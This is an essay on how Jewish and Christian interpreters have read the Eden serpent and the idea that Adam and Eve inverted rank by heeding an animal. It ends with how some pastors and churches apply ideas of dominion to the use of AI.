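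So an ancient audience could have imagined a snake as a guardian, a thief, an enemy of the gods or an omen. These parallels make it hard to argue that no early Israelite could have conceived of a supernatural serpent, but they do not show which idea the writer of Genesis had in mind, or even which of these stories he knew. *Apopis* (2022) describes the American biblical scholar Michael Heiser as holding that biblical imagery either comes from Egyptian and Mesopotamian ideas or argues against them. Writers do both, but if a similarity counts as borrowing and a difference counts as an attack, almost any snake story can serve as background. Genesis's own description of the serpent is better evidence than these parallels.

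### How the serpent became the devil

Genesis never calls the serpent Satan. Leith (2004), in *From Seraph to Satan*, points out that the Hebrew Bible has no devil, and that the Satan in the Book of Job is a heavenly official whose title means "Prosecutor". Shawna Dolansky, in Bible History Daily's *How the Serpent in the Garden Became Satan*, adds that the Hebrew word *satan* can describe any adversary. In Numbers 22 it refers to the messenger God sends to block Balaam's way.

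Many readers find the serpent first identified with the devil in the Wisdom of Solomon, a Jewish book in Greek that Catholics and Orthodox Christians include in the Old Testament. Its author says that death entered the world through the devil's envy (2:24). USCCB's *Wisdom, Chapter 2*, from the United States Catholic bishops' edition, interprets this in a note as the first biblical text to equate the serpent with the devil. The note suggests that the devil may have envied Adam for bearing God's image or for his control over creation. If the devil envied Adam's control, human dominion was the reason for the temptation, which would fit the inversion reading well.

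The verse may not refer to Eden, though. Bullard and Hatton (2004), in *Translation commentary on Wisdom 2:24*, think it could refer to Cain's murder of Abel, the first death in Genesis. Zurawski (2012), in *Separating the Devil from the Diabolos*, argues that the devil does not belong in the verse at all. The Greek word *diabolos* can also mean a human slanderer or enemy, and it has no article here, so the grammar allows his reading. 1 Enoch, another ancient Jewish work, says outright that an angel led Eve astray, but names him Gadreel.

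In Revelation 12:9 the author calls a great dragon "the ancient serpent" and identifies it as the devil and Satan. Dolansky thinks he probably means Leviathan, the sea serpent that God kills in Isaiah 27, and that later Christian writers made the connection with Eden. HuffPost's *Was the Snake in the Garden of Eden Satan?* says that the author means the snake in Genesis. The rest of the scene favours HuffPost's reading. The dragon deceives the world, as the woman in Eden says the serpent deceived her. It waits to devour a woman's child and later makes war on her other offspring (12:17), much as God foretold enmity between the serpent's offspring and Eve's. The author could easily have had Leviathan in mind as well.

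A Christian who accepts Revelation therefore has good reason to believe that Satan was involved in Eden. But Revelation does not settle whether he used a snake or was himself the serpent. Gordon Wenham thinks the narrator of Genesis meant only the powers of evil, which later writers identified as Satan.

The difference matters because people can only be blamed for what they had some chance of knowing. If Satan spoke through a real snake, the humans saw and heard an animal. As far as they could tell, they let one of the beasts in their charge contradict God. The inversion reading would still describe how they behaved, even though they were unknowingly following a more powerful being. If the tempter openly appeared as a heavenly being, they had no reason to treat it as a subordinate.

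### Was the serpent divine from the start?

Heiser was the best-known recent defender of a divine serpent. According to Theopolis Institute's *The Divine Council*, his work has a wide following among Christians but has received little detailed criticism. Gospel-Centered Discipleship's *What Eden Tells Us About Satan*, an excerpt from his book *Demons* (2020), sets out part of his case. Heiser argues that ancient people knew animals do not talk, so they would have taken a talking serpent as a sign that some supernatural power was present. He adds that they would have thought of Eden as a temple where God lived and met with his divine council, the heavenly beings who help him govern, so a heavenly being would not have seemed out of place there. Heiser finds that council in 3:22, where God says that the man has become "like one of us".

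The rest of Heiser's argument depends on two passages in which prophets mock foreign kings. In Ezekiel 28 God addresses the king of Tyre as a guardian cherub who was in Eden, on God's holy mountain, until God threw him out. In Isaiah 14 the king of Babylon plans to make himself like the Most High and ends up in Sheol, the underworld. *The Stones of Fire in Ezekiel 28* argues that in both passages, as in Genesis 3, a proud heavenly being rebels and God casts it down to the ground. Heiser translates *nāḥāš* in Genesis as "the Shining One" and thinks that "snake" is only part of its meaning. He also guesses that the being rebelled because God had given humans such high status.

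Heiser acknowledged that most scholars see no connection, since neither prophet mentions a serpent. Many of them think Ezekiel is comparing the king with Adam. Heiser argued against this view in a podcast episode (Naked Bible Podcast, *NB 143 Transcript*, 2017). The Hebrew of Ezekiel 28:14 is difficult, and a small change in its vowels puts the king *with* the cherub, as in the ancient Greek translation, instead of making him the cherub. If so, the figure God expels from Eden is probably human, and we learn little about the serpent from the passage.

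A reader of Heiser's blog raised another problem. In Genesis 3:14 God curses the serpent "because you have done this", which seems to mean deceiving the woman, whereas the kings' offence is pride. Heiser replied that parallel accounts need not share every detail, citing the gospels as an example. That defence is reasonable when the accounts clearly describe the same event, but here a shared offence would be one of the main pieces of evidence that they do.

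The serpent's speech is also weaker evidence that it was a higher being than it seems. In Numbers 22, Balaam's donkey talks because God opens its mouth, but it is still a donkey. A talking animal shows that something supernatural is happening, but not that the animal itself is a higher being.

Gonzales also argues from grammar that the narrator can call the serpent craftier than every beast of the field without counting it as one of them. Solomon, for example, does not count God among the gods when he says that God is greater than all of them (2 Chronicles 2:5). Gonzales also reads the serpent's punishment as a metaphor for defeat, because in Psalm 72:9 a king's enemies lick the dust, and Joshua's commanders put their feet on the necks of captured kings.

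These examples show that the serpent could have been something other than an animal, but not that it probably was. Schaser, in *The Snake in the Garden*, observes that God compares the serpent with animals again when he curses it, naming both livestock and wild beasts. Neither God nor the narrator ever compares it with angels. The punishment also suits a snake. In Micah 7:17, which Gonzales cites, defeated nations lick dust "like a serpent", an image that works because people associated dust with actual snakes. In Isaiah 65:25, the serpent that eats dust is listed with a wolf, a lamb and a lion.

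Gonzales also argues that the serpent probably ranked above the humans because it acts as their teacher and superior. Meredith Kline noticed the same behaviour but interpreted it as an animal overstepping its rank. The behaviour fits both explanations, since a clever subordinate can act like a superior.

Read by itself, Genesis most naturally describes the serpent as an extraordinary animal. The narrator does not explain how it could talk or how it knew what God was thinking, and Christians can reasonably attribute both to Satan. Heiser's stronger claim, that the serpent was never an animal, depends too much on two disputed poems about foreign kings.

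### Rank by office and rank by ability

Even if Heiser was right, a defender of the inversion reading could answer that rank comes from office rather than ability. A ten-year-old king outranks his chancellor, even though the chancellor knows more about nearly everything. If God appointed humans to rule the earth, perhaps they outranked even a brilliant angel who came into their garden. Several biblical passages support this answer less than they first seem to.

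The writer of Psalm 8 marvels that God made humans "a little lower" than *ʾĕlōhîm* and put everything under their feet. The word *ʾĕlōhîm* can mean God or heavenly beings, and the ancient Greek translation has "angels". The psalmist then lists what humans rule: sheep, oxen, wild animals, birds and fish. Humans can hold this office without superior ability, since an ox is much stronger than the person who drives it. But the list doesn't include angels, and if the Greek translation is right, humans rank below them.

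Hebrews goes further. It describes angels as spirits whom God sends to serve the people who will inherit salvation (1:14). Serving someone does not always mean taking orders from them, since a tutor who serves a young prince can still tell him what to do. But Hebrews also says that God has not put the coming world under angels (2:5–8). It quotes Psalm 8 and says that "everything" leaves nothing out, but adds that we do not yet see everything under human control, so the office it describes is still in the future. Paul also describes a future office in 1 Corinthians 6:3, where he tells Christians who are suing one another that they will one day judge angels.

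Gonzales builds a tentative story from these passages. A high-ranking angel learned that humans, whom God had made lower than the angels, would eventually rule over them. He became jealous and set out to bring the humans down. On this account, Adam and Eve were heirs to an office they did not yet hold. Paul says in Galatians 4:1–2 that an heir who is still a child is under guardians, even though he owns the whole estate. Such a child ought to listen to his guardians most of the time.

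The passages therefore support the general principle that God can appoint a less capable creature to rule a more capable one, but they do not show that Adam outranked an angel in Eden. If the serpent was openly an angel, the humans did not submit to a subordinate, and the inversion reading fails in its usual form. One could argue that a rebel loses the right to command, as an officer does by joining a mutiny. That would explain why the humans owed the serpent no obedience, but it would not put the serpent under their authority.

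The broader principle that nobody's word should outweigh God's applies whatever the serpent was. In 1 Kings 13, God forbids a prophet from Judah to eat or drink in Bethel. An older prophet falsely tells him that an angel has brought new instructions. The younger man believes this and eats, and a lion kills him on the road, even though he thought he was deferring to someone above him. Paul likewise tells the Galatians to reject a different gospel even if an angel preaches it (1:8).

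### When the subject knows more than the ruler

Even if the serpent was an animal, it seemed to know things that the humans did not. They could have listened to it and still ruled, as Pharaoh did with Joseph, because knowing more does not give a subject the right to decide.

An adviser's ability also does not show whether he means well. Ea was just as clever when he saved Uta-napishti as when he kept Adapa from becoming immortal, and both men followed his advice. A ruler therefore needs a way to check advice without knowing as much as the adviser. The woman had such a check, because she could see that the serpent was recommending what God had forbidden, even without understanding the tree. Similarly, a king who cannot follow his treasurer's accounts can still refuse to sign an illegal tax.

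This check doesn't help when the advice is permitted and the only question is whether it is wise. The ruler then has to look at the adviser's record, ask someone else, or try the idea on a small scale. Gilgamesh planned a trial of this kind when he meant to feed some of the plant to an old man before eating any himself.

The ruler also has to be able to refuse advice. When he delegates work, he keeps the authority to take it back, but he may become unable to do so if he no longer understands the work and has nobody else to do it. If a king approves every proposal for that reason, his adviser is governing in practice. Genesis 3 is a poor guide to this gradual reversal of roles, because the woman followed a single piece of advice on a matter where she already knew what God had said. The gradual kind is more likely where AI systems are more competent than the people they advise.

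## How Jewish and Christian interpreters have used the reversal

Jewish and Christian interpreters have often found a reversal of rank in the Eden story, but many of them place it after the sin. They thought animals stopped obeying humans as a punishment for humans' disobedience to God. The inversion reading places the reversal in the sin itself, when the humans took the serpent's advice. The two views are compatible, but the first does not imply the second. Before the twentieth century, even writers who faulted the humans for listening to an animal seldom treated this as the root of the Fall.

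### The animals' rebellion as a punishment

The most vivid version of the punishment comes from the Greek *Life of Adam and Eve*, an ancient retelling of the couple's life after they leave the garden. Reading Acts' *The Apocalypse of Adam and Eve* says the scholar M. D. Johnson dates a Hebrew original to near the end of the first century and the Greek translation to the fourth. In IATH's *Apocalypse of Moses*, Gary Anderson's English translation under the book's other title, Adam is dying in great pain and sends Eve and their son Seth to beg for healing oil from a tree in paradise. On the way, a wild beast attacks Seth. Eve asks how it dares to fight the image of God, and whether it has forgotten that it became subject to that image long ago. The beast replies that she is in no position to complain, because the rule of the beasts began when she opened her mouth to eat from the forbidden tree,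 and the animals' nature changed as a result.

Seth then orders the beast to be silent and to keep away from the image of God until the day of judgment. It obeys, but it leaves him wounded. Humans in this book can still command animals, but they can no longer count on being obeyed. Eve later recalls that when God sentenced Adam, he said the beasts Adam had ruled would rebel because Adam had not kept the commandment (24.4).

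Scholars disagree about whether the beast is an animal. Nir (2008), in *The struggle between the ‘image of God’ and Satan*, argues that Seth is fighting Satan and that the scene belongs in a Christian context. In a parallel version in IATH's *Encounter with the Beast*, Seth calls his attacker a "cursed enemy of the truth", which gives her some support. If she is right, the episode is weak evidence of what Jews believed about animals. But the beast's complaint that "our nature" changed when Eve ate suits an animal better than Satan, who in this book fell before the humans did.

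Eve's account of the temptation comes closer to the inversion reading than Genesis does. God has divided the animals between the couple, the males to Adam and the females to Eve, and each of them guards a part of paradise. The devil goes to Adam's part, asks the serpent why it eats the couple's weeds when it could have the food of paradise, and proposes that they get Adam thrown out. The serpent fears God but lends the devil its mouth, so a subordinate with a grievance joins a plot against its ruler. The serpent tells Eve that it is sorry to see her and Adam living "like animals". It then tells her to follow it and makes her swear to share the fruit with her husband, whereas in Genesis it never gives an order.

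God also tells Eve, in an accusation missing from Genesis, that she has "hearkened to the serpent" and broken his commandment (25.1). The writer evidently thought that listening to the serpent was part of her offence. It is less clear whether the serpent's low rank made the offence worse, because the tempter first appears to Eve as an angel singing hymns, and she may have believed she was taking advice from a superior.

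In the early fifth century, the North African bishop Augustine argued in *City of God* that man's disobedience was especially wicked because God had made him in his own image, set him above the other animals and given him a single easy command. The punishment was further disobedience, this time within the person. People cannot keep their own minds calm, and their bodies fall ill, age and die against their will. Augustine adds that man could not do everything in paradise either, but he wanted only what he could do, whereas now he wants what he cannot do.

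Augustine accepts most of the premises of the inversion reading. Earlier in the same book he describes the serpent as living in Eden with the couple, harmless and subject to them, until the devil took it as his mouthpiece. Yet he thinks the couple sinned by despising God's authority out of pride, and he never concludes that they sinned by heeding a subordinate. In his view Adam ate because he could not bear to be parted from his only companion, not because the serpent deceived him. Augustine compares him with Solomon, who worshipped idols he did not believe in to please the women he loved.

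The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas writes that man's punishment for disobeying God was the disobedience of the creatures that should have been subject to him, so no animal disobeyed him before the sin. In the same article of the *Summa Theologiae*, *Whether Adam in the state of innocence had mastership over the animals* (CCEL), he gives three reasons why human mastery is natural. First, less perfect things exist for the use of more perfect ones. Plants draw on the earth, animals eat plants, and people use both. Second, God's providence governs lower creatures through higher ones, and humans are higher because they bear his image. Third, animals have a kind of good sense, but only by instinct and for particular tasks, whereas humans can reason about practical matters of every kind.

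This last argument rests human rule partly on ability, so an animal that understood more than the humans in Eden would seem to have some claim to lead them. Aquinas could avoid this difficulty because, like most Christians, he believed that the devil was speaking through the serpent. But he also held that angels are naturally higher than humans, and the devil is a fallen angel. His system gives a good reason not to follow an ordinary snake, but it explains much less well why rank should have warned Adam and Eve about this one.

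Aquinas considers the objection that only a rational creature can take a command. He replies that cranes follow a leader and bees obey their queen, so animals could have obeyed humans willingly, as some domestic animals still do. He also rejects the idea that fierce animals were once tame with one another. He says human sin changed the animals' obedience to humans but not their nature, and lions and falcons would have eaten meat before the Fall too. In the *Life of Adam and Eve*, by contrast, the beast says that the nature of its kind did change.

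If the punishment fitted the crime, the punishment is a clue to what these writers thought the crime was. When inferiors disobey humans, they do to humans what humans did to God, which suggests that the crime was breaking God's command. If the crime had been taking direction from an inferior, a fitting punishment would have been for animals to govern humans. The beast's remark about "the rule of the beasts" comes close to this idea, but neither Augustine nor Aquinas proposes it.

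### The serpent as a lost servant

Some rabbis thought that God had meant the serpent to work for humans. This comes up in the Babylonian Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and debate, in a discussion of whether Adam was allowed to eat meat (Sanhedrin 59b). Rav, a leading third-century rabbi, held that he was not. The objection was that God had given Adam rule over the fish, and people rule fish mainly by eating them. The reply was that ruling means putting creatures to work. As evidence that fish can work, the rabbis cited a colleague's question about whether a man who drives a wagon with a goat and a fish together breaks the law against yoking different animals. Birds can work too, because farmers could thresh grain with geese or cocks.

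The rabbis then apply the last phrase of Genesis 1:28, about every living thing that moves on the earth, to the serpent. Rabbi Simeon ben Manassia laments that the world lost a "great servant" when God cursed it. Without the curse, he says, every Israelite would have owned two valuable serpents and sent one north and the other south to fetch jewels and pearls. A man could also have fastened a thong under a serpent's tail and had it haul soil for his garden.

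Genesis only implies that human dominion covers the serpent, but here the rabbis say so directly. Rabbi Simeon, however, regrets the loss of the serpent's labour and does not accuse Adam and Eve of taking orders from their own servant. In a saying shortly afterwards, Rabbi Judah ben Tema describes Adam reclining in Eden while angels roast his meat and strain his wine. The serpent sees this and envies him. Adam's high rank therefore explains why the serpent attacked him, but not what Adam did wrong.

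New Light Congregation's *The Fall of the Serpent* (2023) recounts a related tradition from the rabbinic commentary *Avot de-Rabbi Natan*, in which the serpent plans to kill Adam, marry Eve and become king of the whole world, walking upright and eating every delicacy. God's sentence defeats each ambition. The serpent becomes the most cursed of animals instead of king, and Eve's enemy instead of her husband, and it will have to crawl and eat dirt.

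The rabbis behind this tradition believed that the serpent wanted to overturn the order of rank. They seem to have inferred this from its punishment, since Genesis mentions no such plan. Their reading supports the view that God punished the serpent for rising above its place, but it blames the serpent for the reversal. The serpent's plot does not by itself show that the humans did anything wrong.

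### Who answers for bad advice

The rabbis also asked, in Sanhedrin 29a, what the serpent could have said in its own defence. Their discussion begins with court procedure. If a man who has admitted to a debt does not plead that he was joking, the judges do not raise that defence for him. In a capital case they must argue on the defendant's behalf even if he is silent, unless he is a *mesit*, someone who has incited another Jew to worship idols. Rabbi Samuel bar Nahman, citing Rabbi Jonathan, derives this exception from Eden, where God questioned the man and the woman but sentenced the serpent without hearing a defence.

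Rabbi Simlai adds that the serpent could have made many arguments. The one the Talmud gives is that when a teacher and a pupil contradict each other, people should listen to the teacher. God was the teacher and had told the humans not to eat. The serpent was at most a pupil, so Eve should have ignored it. This defense works only by blaming Eve, and it gets stronger the more obvious it was that she should have rejected the serpent's advice.

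The same reasoning supports a wider rule of Jewish law. Ohr Somayach's *Sanhedrin 23* explains that when one person sends another to commit a sin, the person who commits it is responsible, not the sender. The agent already had orders from God and should have put them first.

Taken without limits, the serpent's plea that Eve should have listened to God would excuse anyone who talks other people into wrongdoing. The medieval commentators known as Tosafot noticed that every inciter to idolatry could say the same of his victim. They answered that the serpent was a special case because God had never commanded it not to entice anyone. God could judge it only for the harm that followed, which depended on Eve's choice. An inciter to idolatry, however, breaks a law by inciting, even if nobody listens. Tosafot therefore distinguish between blaming an adviser for the advice itself and blaming him for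 its results, and the serpent's plea is a defence only against the second.

Tosafot also doubted that the serpent was a *mesit*, an inciter in the legal sense. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Snake's Sin and Its Punishment*, the French commentator Rashi followed the Talmud in treating the serpent as one, while Tosafot and another medieval commentator, Chizkuni, objected that the word applies only to someone who promotes idolatry. Rashi's view fits the inversion reading better, since people who worship an idol put a created thing in God's place. But Eve did not worship the serpent, and nothing in Genesis suggests that it asked her to.

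In *A Talmudic Motion to Retry the Snake*, the American rabbi Klapper (2014) reviews how later lawyers extended the argument. According to a note on one legal code, God tried the serpent in the heavenly court, where the plea would have worked, so people who send others to do wrong must be free even of moral blame. A note on another work limits this to cases where the agent gains something from the sin, as when he eats forbidden food. Klapper finds this restriction morally tone-deaf, because someone who tempts another person only to make him sin is worse than a tempter who wants something for himself. He also calls both notes "literarily tone-deaf", since the Talmud's discussion assumes that the serpent's trial is a valid model for human justice.

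Klapper suggests that the Talmud bars the plea because nobody should be able to escape responsibility for influencing other people's decisions. "Freedom and influence can coexist," he says. This is the most convincing account of the case because it holds Eve responsible for eating and the serpent responsible for persuading her, without reducing the guilt of either. It also fits Genesis, where God punishes all three offenders and accepts nobody's attempt to blame another.

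The plea assumes that the person taking the advice knows what the teacher said. Eve told the serpent that God had forbidden them even to touch the tree, though he had not. In a story the rabbis built on her mistake, the serpent pushed her against the tree and pointed out that she was still alive, so eating would not kill her either. The push gave her some evidence for what she came to believe, although it tested a rule that God never made. Klapper thinks Adam added the ban on touching when he passed on the command, without telling her that it was his own.

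The serpent's push also matters legally. Ritva, a medieval Spanish commentator, held that a tempter who uses action and not just words is liable for the result. Rabbi Meir Shapiro used this to explain why the crafty serpent said nothing at its trial. In his reading, the serpent shared Eve's belief that touching the tree was the sin. It had forced her to touch the tree, so it assumed it was liable and could not defend itself. God knew that the sin was eating, which the serpent had brought about only by talking, but he chose not to point this out.

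The plea has a further limit that the commentators do not discuss. If a pharmacist's assistant tells a customer to take double the dose that the doctor prescribed, the customer should follow the doctor. But if the assistant claims that the doctor has just telephoned to change the prescription, a customer who takes the double dose believes he is following the doctor. The serpent's advice was more like the first case. The serpent told Eve that God's warning was false and offered a motive for it, but never claimed that God had withdrawn the command. The plea therefore applies to her, although the push would make her mistake easier to forgive.

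The plea ranks the serpent below God, but not below Eve. A pupil may know far more than the person he is advising, and the defence would work just as well if the serpent had been an angel. A rabbi who thought of the serpent as Adam's servant could have made a much sharper argument, that masters should not take orders from their servants. The Talmud does not include this argument, though its absence proves little, since Rabbi Simlai believed there were many possible arguments. Still, the plea as it stands is no evidence that the rabbis held the inversion reading.

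### Eve's failure to rule

The fourth-century Christian writers came closer to the inversion reading. Ephrem believed that God created everything on earth for humans or their service and that the serpent ranked low, which could support that reading, but he did not adopt it. He used the serpent's rank mainly to reject the couple's excuse that a cleverer creature had outwitted them, and he blamed their own greed.

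John Chrysostom, who preached on Genesis in Antioch and later became archbishop of Constantinople, did adopt the reversal, but only in one part of his interpretation. His first complaint is about Eve's conversation with the serpent. In a passage that appears in Catholic Analects' *eve and serpent* (2021), he says that she should have fled from the serpent's advice and cursed it for speaking against God's command. Instead, she carelessly told it everything God had said, which Chrysostom compares to casting pearls before swine. For Chrysostom, as for Kline, the trouble began before she touched the fruit. But the serpent should have alarmed her because it contradicted God, which a human speaker could also have done.

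The English minister Matthew Henry gave much the same advice in his early eighteenth-century commentary, which is on Bible Gateway. He thinks that curiosity, and perhaps surprise at hearing a serpent speak, kept Eve talking when she should have sent it away at once. He concludes that people should not discuss a temptation with the tempter. He does not mention the serpent's rank.

Chrysostom uses rank to explain why God put Eve under her husband. In Catena Bible's *Unto the woman he said*, he imagines God telling her that she deserted her equal, who shared her nature, and chose to talk with the serpent and take its advice. God continues, "since you did not know how to rule, learn well how to be ruled". Chrysostom makes the inversion reading explicit here. Eve had authority and failed to use it, because she took an animal's advice when she should have stayed with her equal.

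The words are Chrysostom's own, since God gives no reason for the woman's sentence in Genesis. The reasoning is also weak, because Adam ate too, and one woman's failure to govern a snake is a poor argument for putting wives under their husbands. Chrysostom's point about the animal does not depend on this conclusion, and he even assumes that the man and woman were equals when they had charge of it.

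Elsewhere he drew almost the opposite lesson from the same conversation. Augustine quotes a bishop, evidently Chrysostom, on how humans lost their command of the animals (the online patristic library BKV has the passage in French translation). The bishop argues that animals originally feared and obeyed humans. Adam showed no fear when God brought him the animals to name, and Eve would not have stayed to talk with the serpent if animals had frightened her. On this reading, her calmness is evidence that she still ruled them. The two arguments are compatible if she had authority over the serpent when the conversation began and failed to use it, but then talking to an animal cannot have been a fault in itself.

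Chrysostom describes a similar failure in the inner life. In *Homilies on Genesis*, he describes the soul as a queen who should govern the body, and complains that people have dethroned her and made her obey the pleasures of the flesh. He blames people for handing over control, whereas Augustine treats the body's disobedience as a penalty they suffer. Chrysostom's view is much closer to the inversion reading of Eve.

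The strongest older statement of the reading is in the commentary of John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer (CCEL, *Genesis 3:1-13*). Calvin explains why Moses, whom he takes to be the author, mentions a serpent but not Satan. His main answer is that Moses was writing for uneducated people and that God kept clearer teaching for the time of Christ. He adds that the animal makes human ingratitude more obvious. Adam and Eve knew that God had put all the animals under them, yet they let "one of their own slaves" lead them into rebellion. The sight of any animal should have reminded them of God's authority and goodness. When the serpent turned against its Creator, they failed to punish it and, "in violation of all lawful order", submitted to it.

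Calvin's comment already contains nearly all of Kline's version: the humans' rank, their duty to act against the serpent, and their submission to it. Calvin also thought that Satan was aiming at the created order. On Calvin's reading, Satan could not drag God from his throne, so he attacked humans, in whom God's image shone, knowing that their ruin would throw the whole world into confusion.

But when Calvin asks what the sin was, he does not mention the serpent's rank. He calls it childish to blame appetite, since the garden was full of excellent fruit. He thinks Augustine was nearer the truth in blaming pride, but that unbelief came first. In his account, the couple stopped believing God's word, which made them ambitious, and ambition led to rebellion. He thinks even the serpent's opening words were dangerous, because they prompted Eve to look for a reason behind the command, and people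 who obey God only when they can see his reasons are close to disobeying him. In his view, submitting to a slave made the sin more disgraceful, but it would have been the same sin with a different tempter.

Two of his other comments are hard to reconcile with the charge that the couple failed to punish the serpent. He sees nothing wrong in Eve's talking to it, because humans and animals were not yet enemies and she regarded it as a domestic animal. He also finds it incredible that Adam was present, though he thinks Adam may have joined her soon afterwards and heard about the conversation from her. If Adam was absent, the duty to silence the serpent fell first on Eve, whereas Kline assigns it mainly to Adam.

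### Adam as priest, king and judge

Kline and the American New Testament scholar G. K. Beale made the reversal much more important than Calvin had. In *Kingdom Prologue*, Kline connects it with the tree of the knowledge of good and evil. To know good and evil, he argues, can mean to decide between them as a judge does. Solomon asks for this ability when he becomes king (1 Kings 3:9). Kline therefore thinks the tree was a place of judgment and that the serpent's arrival gave Adam his first case. Adam should have found the serpent guilty of slandering God, but he and Eve accepted its verdict on God by eating.

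Beale, in *The Temple and the Church's Mission* (2004), presents Eden as the first temple. God walks in the garden, as he later walks among the Israelites in their camp. People enter both the garden and the later sanctuary from the east, and the sanctuary's lampstand is shaped like a tree. Adam is a priest as well as a king, so he has to keep anything unclean out of the garden while extending it across the earth. He fails when he admits the serpent, which he should have ruled, and lets it rule him by listening to it. The cherubim then take over as guards.

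This is the most developed form of the inversion reading. It joins the command to subdue the earth in 1:28 with the instruction to guard the garden in 2:15. On this reading, the reversal is more than an embarrassing detail, because humans who obey a creature they were meant to rule give up the whole purpose of their office, like a judge who takes instructions from the defendant, even if the defendant is right about something.

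There is less evidence that Adam was meant to judge the serpent than that he was meant to guard the garden. God never tells Adam to try anyone or to expel an animal. When God questions Adam, he asks only about the fruit, which is odd if Adam had already failed as a judge. Calling the serpent unclean also assumes a distinction between clean and unclean animals that Genesis has not yet made. God has called everything he made very good, and he brought the animals to Adam himself. Adam would therefore have had no reason to remove the serpent just because it was an animal. His duty to remove it would have begun only when it contradicted God.

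Kline and Beale use the rest of the Bible to fill these gaps. They compare Adam with Israel's priests and with Jesus, who refuses Satan's proposals in the wilderness and so succeeds where Adam failed. Christians have good reasons to read the story this way, but this theological reconstruction of Adam's job gives him duties that Genesis does not.

### The ecological criticism of dominion

All these versions assume that human rule over animals is good. The American historian Lynn White challenged that assumption in *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis*, a 1967 article in *Science*. He called Western Christianity "the most anthropocentric religion the world has seen". In his account, Christians learned from Genesis that God had made everything in nature to serve humans, and they stopped believing in the spirits that pagans had found in trees, springs and hills. They therefore no longer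 had to placate a spirit before felling a tree or damming a stream. White thought this helped to produce technology built on the view that nature is something to exploit.

Ephrem's statement that everything on earth exists for humans or their service is almost exactly the belief White describes. White thought this belief was strongest in the Latin West, but Ephrem wrote in Syriac, near the eastern edge of the Roman Empire. Rabbi Simeon's jewel-hunting serpents also show how easily a reader could think of animals as equipment.

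Other passages fit White's account less well. Rav believed that Adam ruled the animals but was not allowed to eat them. Aquinas says that before the Fall humans needed no animals for food, clothing or transport, and used them only to learn about their natures. Both men could imagine humans ruling animals without killing them, at least in Eden. Aquinas was much more permissive about the world after Eden, and he quotes Aristotle's opinion that hunting wild animals is just and natural.

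In *Aquinas' Inconsistency on the Nature and the Treatment of Animals*, the American philosopher Barad criticises Aquinas using his own premises. Aquinas ranks animals above plants and plants above lifeless objects, and he thinks that the higher value of humans entitles them to better treatment. Barad replies that, for the same reason, animals should be treated better than mere things. If she is right, a ranking of creatures does not by itself permit the higher ones to do as they like with the lower, and a defender of the inversion reading can keep the ranking while rejecting the exploitation.

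The English biblical scholar Richard Bauckham agrees with White that people have used dominion to justify exploiting nature, but he traces this use more to Greek philosophy, Renaissance humanism and Francis Bacon's programme for science than to Genesis. Aquinas's appeal to Aristotle is a small example of the Greek influence. In *Bible and Ecology* (2010), Bauckham argues that humans are first of all members of a community of creatures. God blesses the fish and birds before he blesses humans, and he gives humans and land animals their food in the same speech (1:29–30). In Job 38–39 God describes wild animals that live without human help or control, and in Psalm 104 humans are one of many kinds of creature that depend on him.

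Bauckham grants that humans have a special responsibility, which he compares with the law of the king in Deuteronomy 17. Under that law, Israel's king is one of his people's brothers and must not think himself above them. The law also requires him to keep a copy of God's commandments, read it all his life and never turn aside from them. Such a king may listen to any of his subjects, but he may not let one of them talk him out of obeying the commandments.

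Calvin was appalled that the humans followed a slave. If this comparison applies to Eden, the serpent was a fellow creature, and its low rank would not make their offence worse. Talking with it would not have degraded them, and they might have learned something from it, since Job tells his friends to ask the animals and let them teach (Job 12:7). In Bauckham's view, humans still have a responsibility that the serpent lacks, so they could still be wrong to let it decide for them.

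## How theologians apply the story to AI advice and recommendations

Calvin accused Adam and Eve of submitting to one of their own slaves. To accuse a chatbot's user of the same thing, a theologian would have to argue that God put humans over their machines, that the user gave a machine's word more weight than God's, and that the user thereby gave up the human office of ruling. Hardly anyone seems to have made this argument in full. A sample of 24 sermons, articles, blog posts and church documents on AI and technology contains no clear example, though one American pastor's newsletter comes close. Two personal blogs, a magazine article and a local column mention the serpent but make a different point. Eight other pieces use another part of the Eden story, and the remaining eleven rely on dominion, idols or stories from elsewhere. None of the five pieces that compare AI with the serpent or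 its promises is a church document or a work of academic theology. The sample is small and uneven, however, and preachers may well make the comparison in sermons that nobody writes down.

The inversion reading may also be unfamiliar to most churchgoers. *Who Has Dominion, Man or Animal?* credits it to a pastor's offhand remark and says the idea was new to its author.

### One pastor's test for uses of AI

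*Tools, Not Taskmasters*, by the American pastor pastormiles, comes closest to the full argument. He draws on Psalm 8 and Genesis 1:28 to argue that authority should run from God through humans, as his deputies, to the rest of creation. He thinks Satan wanted that authority for himself and has tried to control humans since Eden. The serpent began with "the redirection of trust", away from God and towards a false promise of independence. In the pastor's view, people continue Satan's project whenever they use AI to manage other people instead of serving them.

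He proposes judging any use of AI by whether it extends people's capacity to rule creation or gives a system and its owners rule over people. A writer who uses AI to draft faster passes this test, as does a pastor who uses it to research a sermon. A government that uses it to track and score its citizens fails, as does an employer who uses it to replace workers and keeps all the gains. He admits that most real cases are mixed.

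The pastor says AI has no soul or will, and that a spirit could no more possess it than it could possess a spreadsheet. He criticizes what a system does to people, whatever its designers intended. He therefore doesn't have to show that the software has a malicious mind, as a direct comparison with the serpent would seem to require.

His account of Satan depends heavily on Isaiah 14, a poem about the king of Babylon that most scholars do not connect with Eden. But the test does not need it. In Genesis 1:28, God gives humans rule over animals and does not mention ruling one another, which is enough reason to object to a system through which a few people control the rest.

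More importantly, the test differs from the inversion reading in how it treats deference. Adam and Eve listened to the serpent, but a worker whose employer scores her with software has not listened to anyone and may have had no choice. The pastor who lets a chatbot do his research has deferred to it a little, yet he passes the test. So the nearest thing to an inversion argument about AI permits most of the conduct that the inversion reading would question. What worries pastormiles is that five to seven companies control the leading systems and can build their own assumptions into them. He uses AI every day and builds products with it.

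He also quotes a Christian enthusiast who tells believers to "Take Dominion over AI" by learning it and using it for God's glory. Both men start from the same verse. Dominion means that people should stay in charge when they use AI, but it does not by itself determine how much they should use it.

### Dominion without the serpent

Churches more often reach this conclusion without mentioning Eden's serpent. In a 2019 statement of principles organised by the Southern Baptist Convention's public-policy agency, evangelical leaders said that no one should use technology to usurp or subvert the dominion God entrusted to humanity. Their position is close to the conclusion of an inversion argument, but they based it on the image of God.

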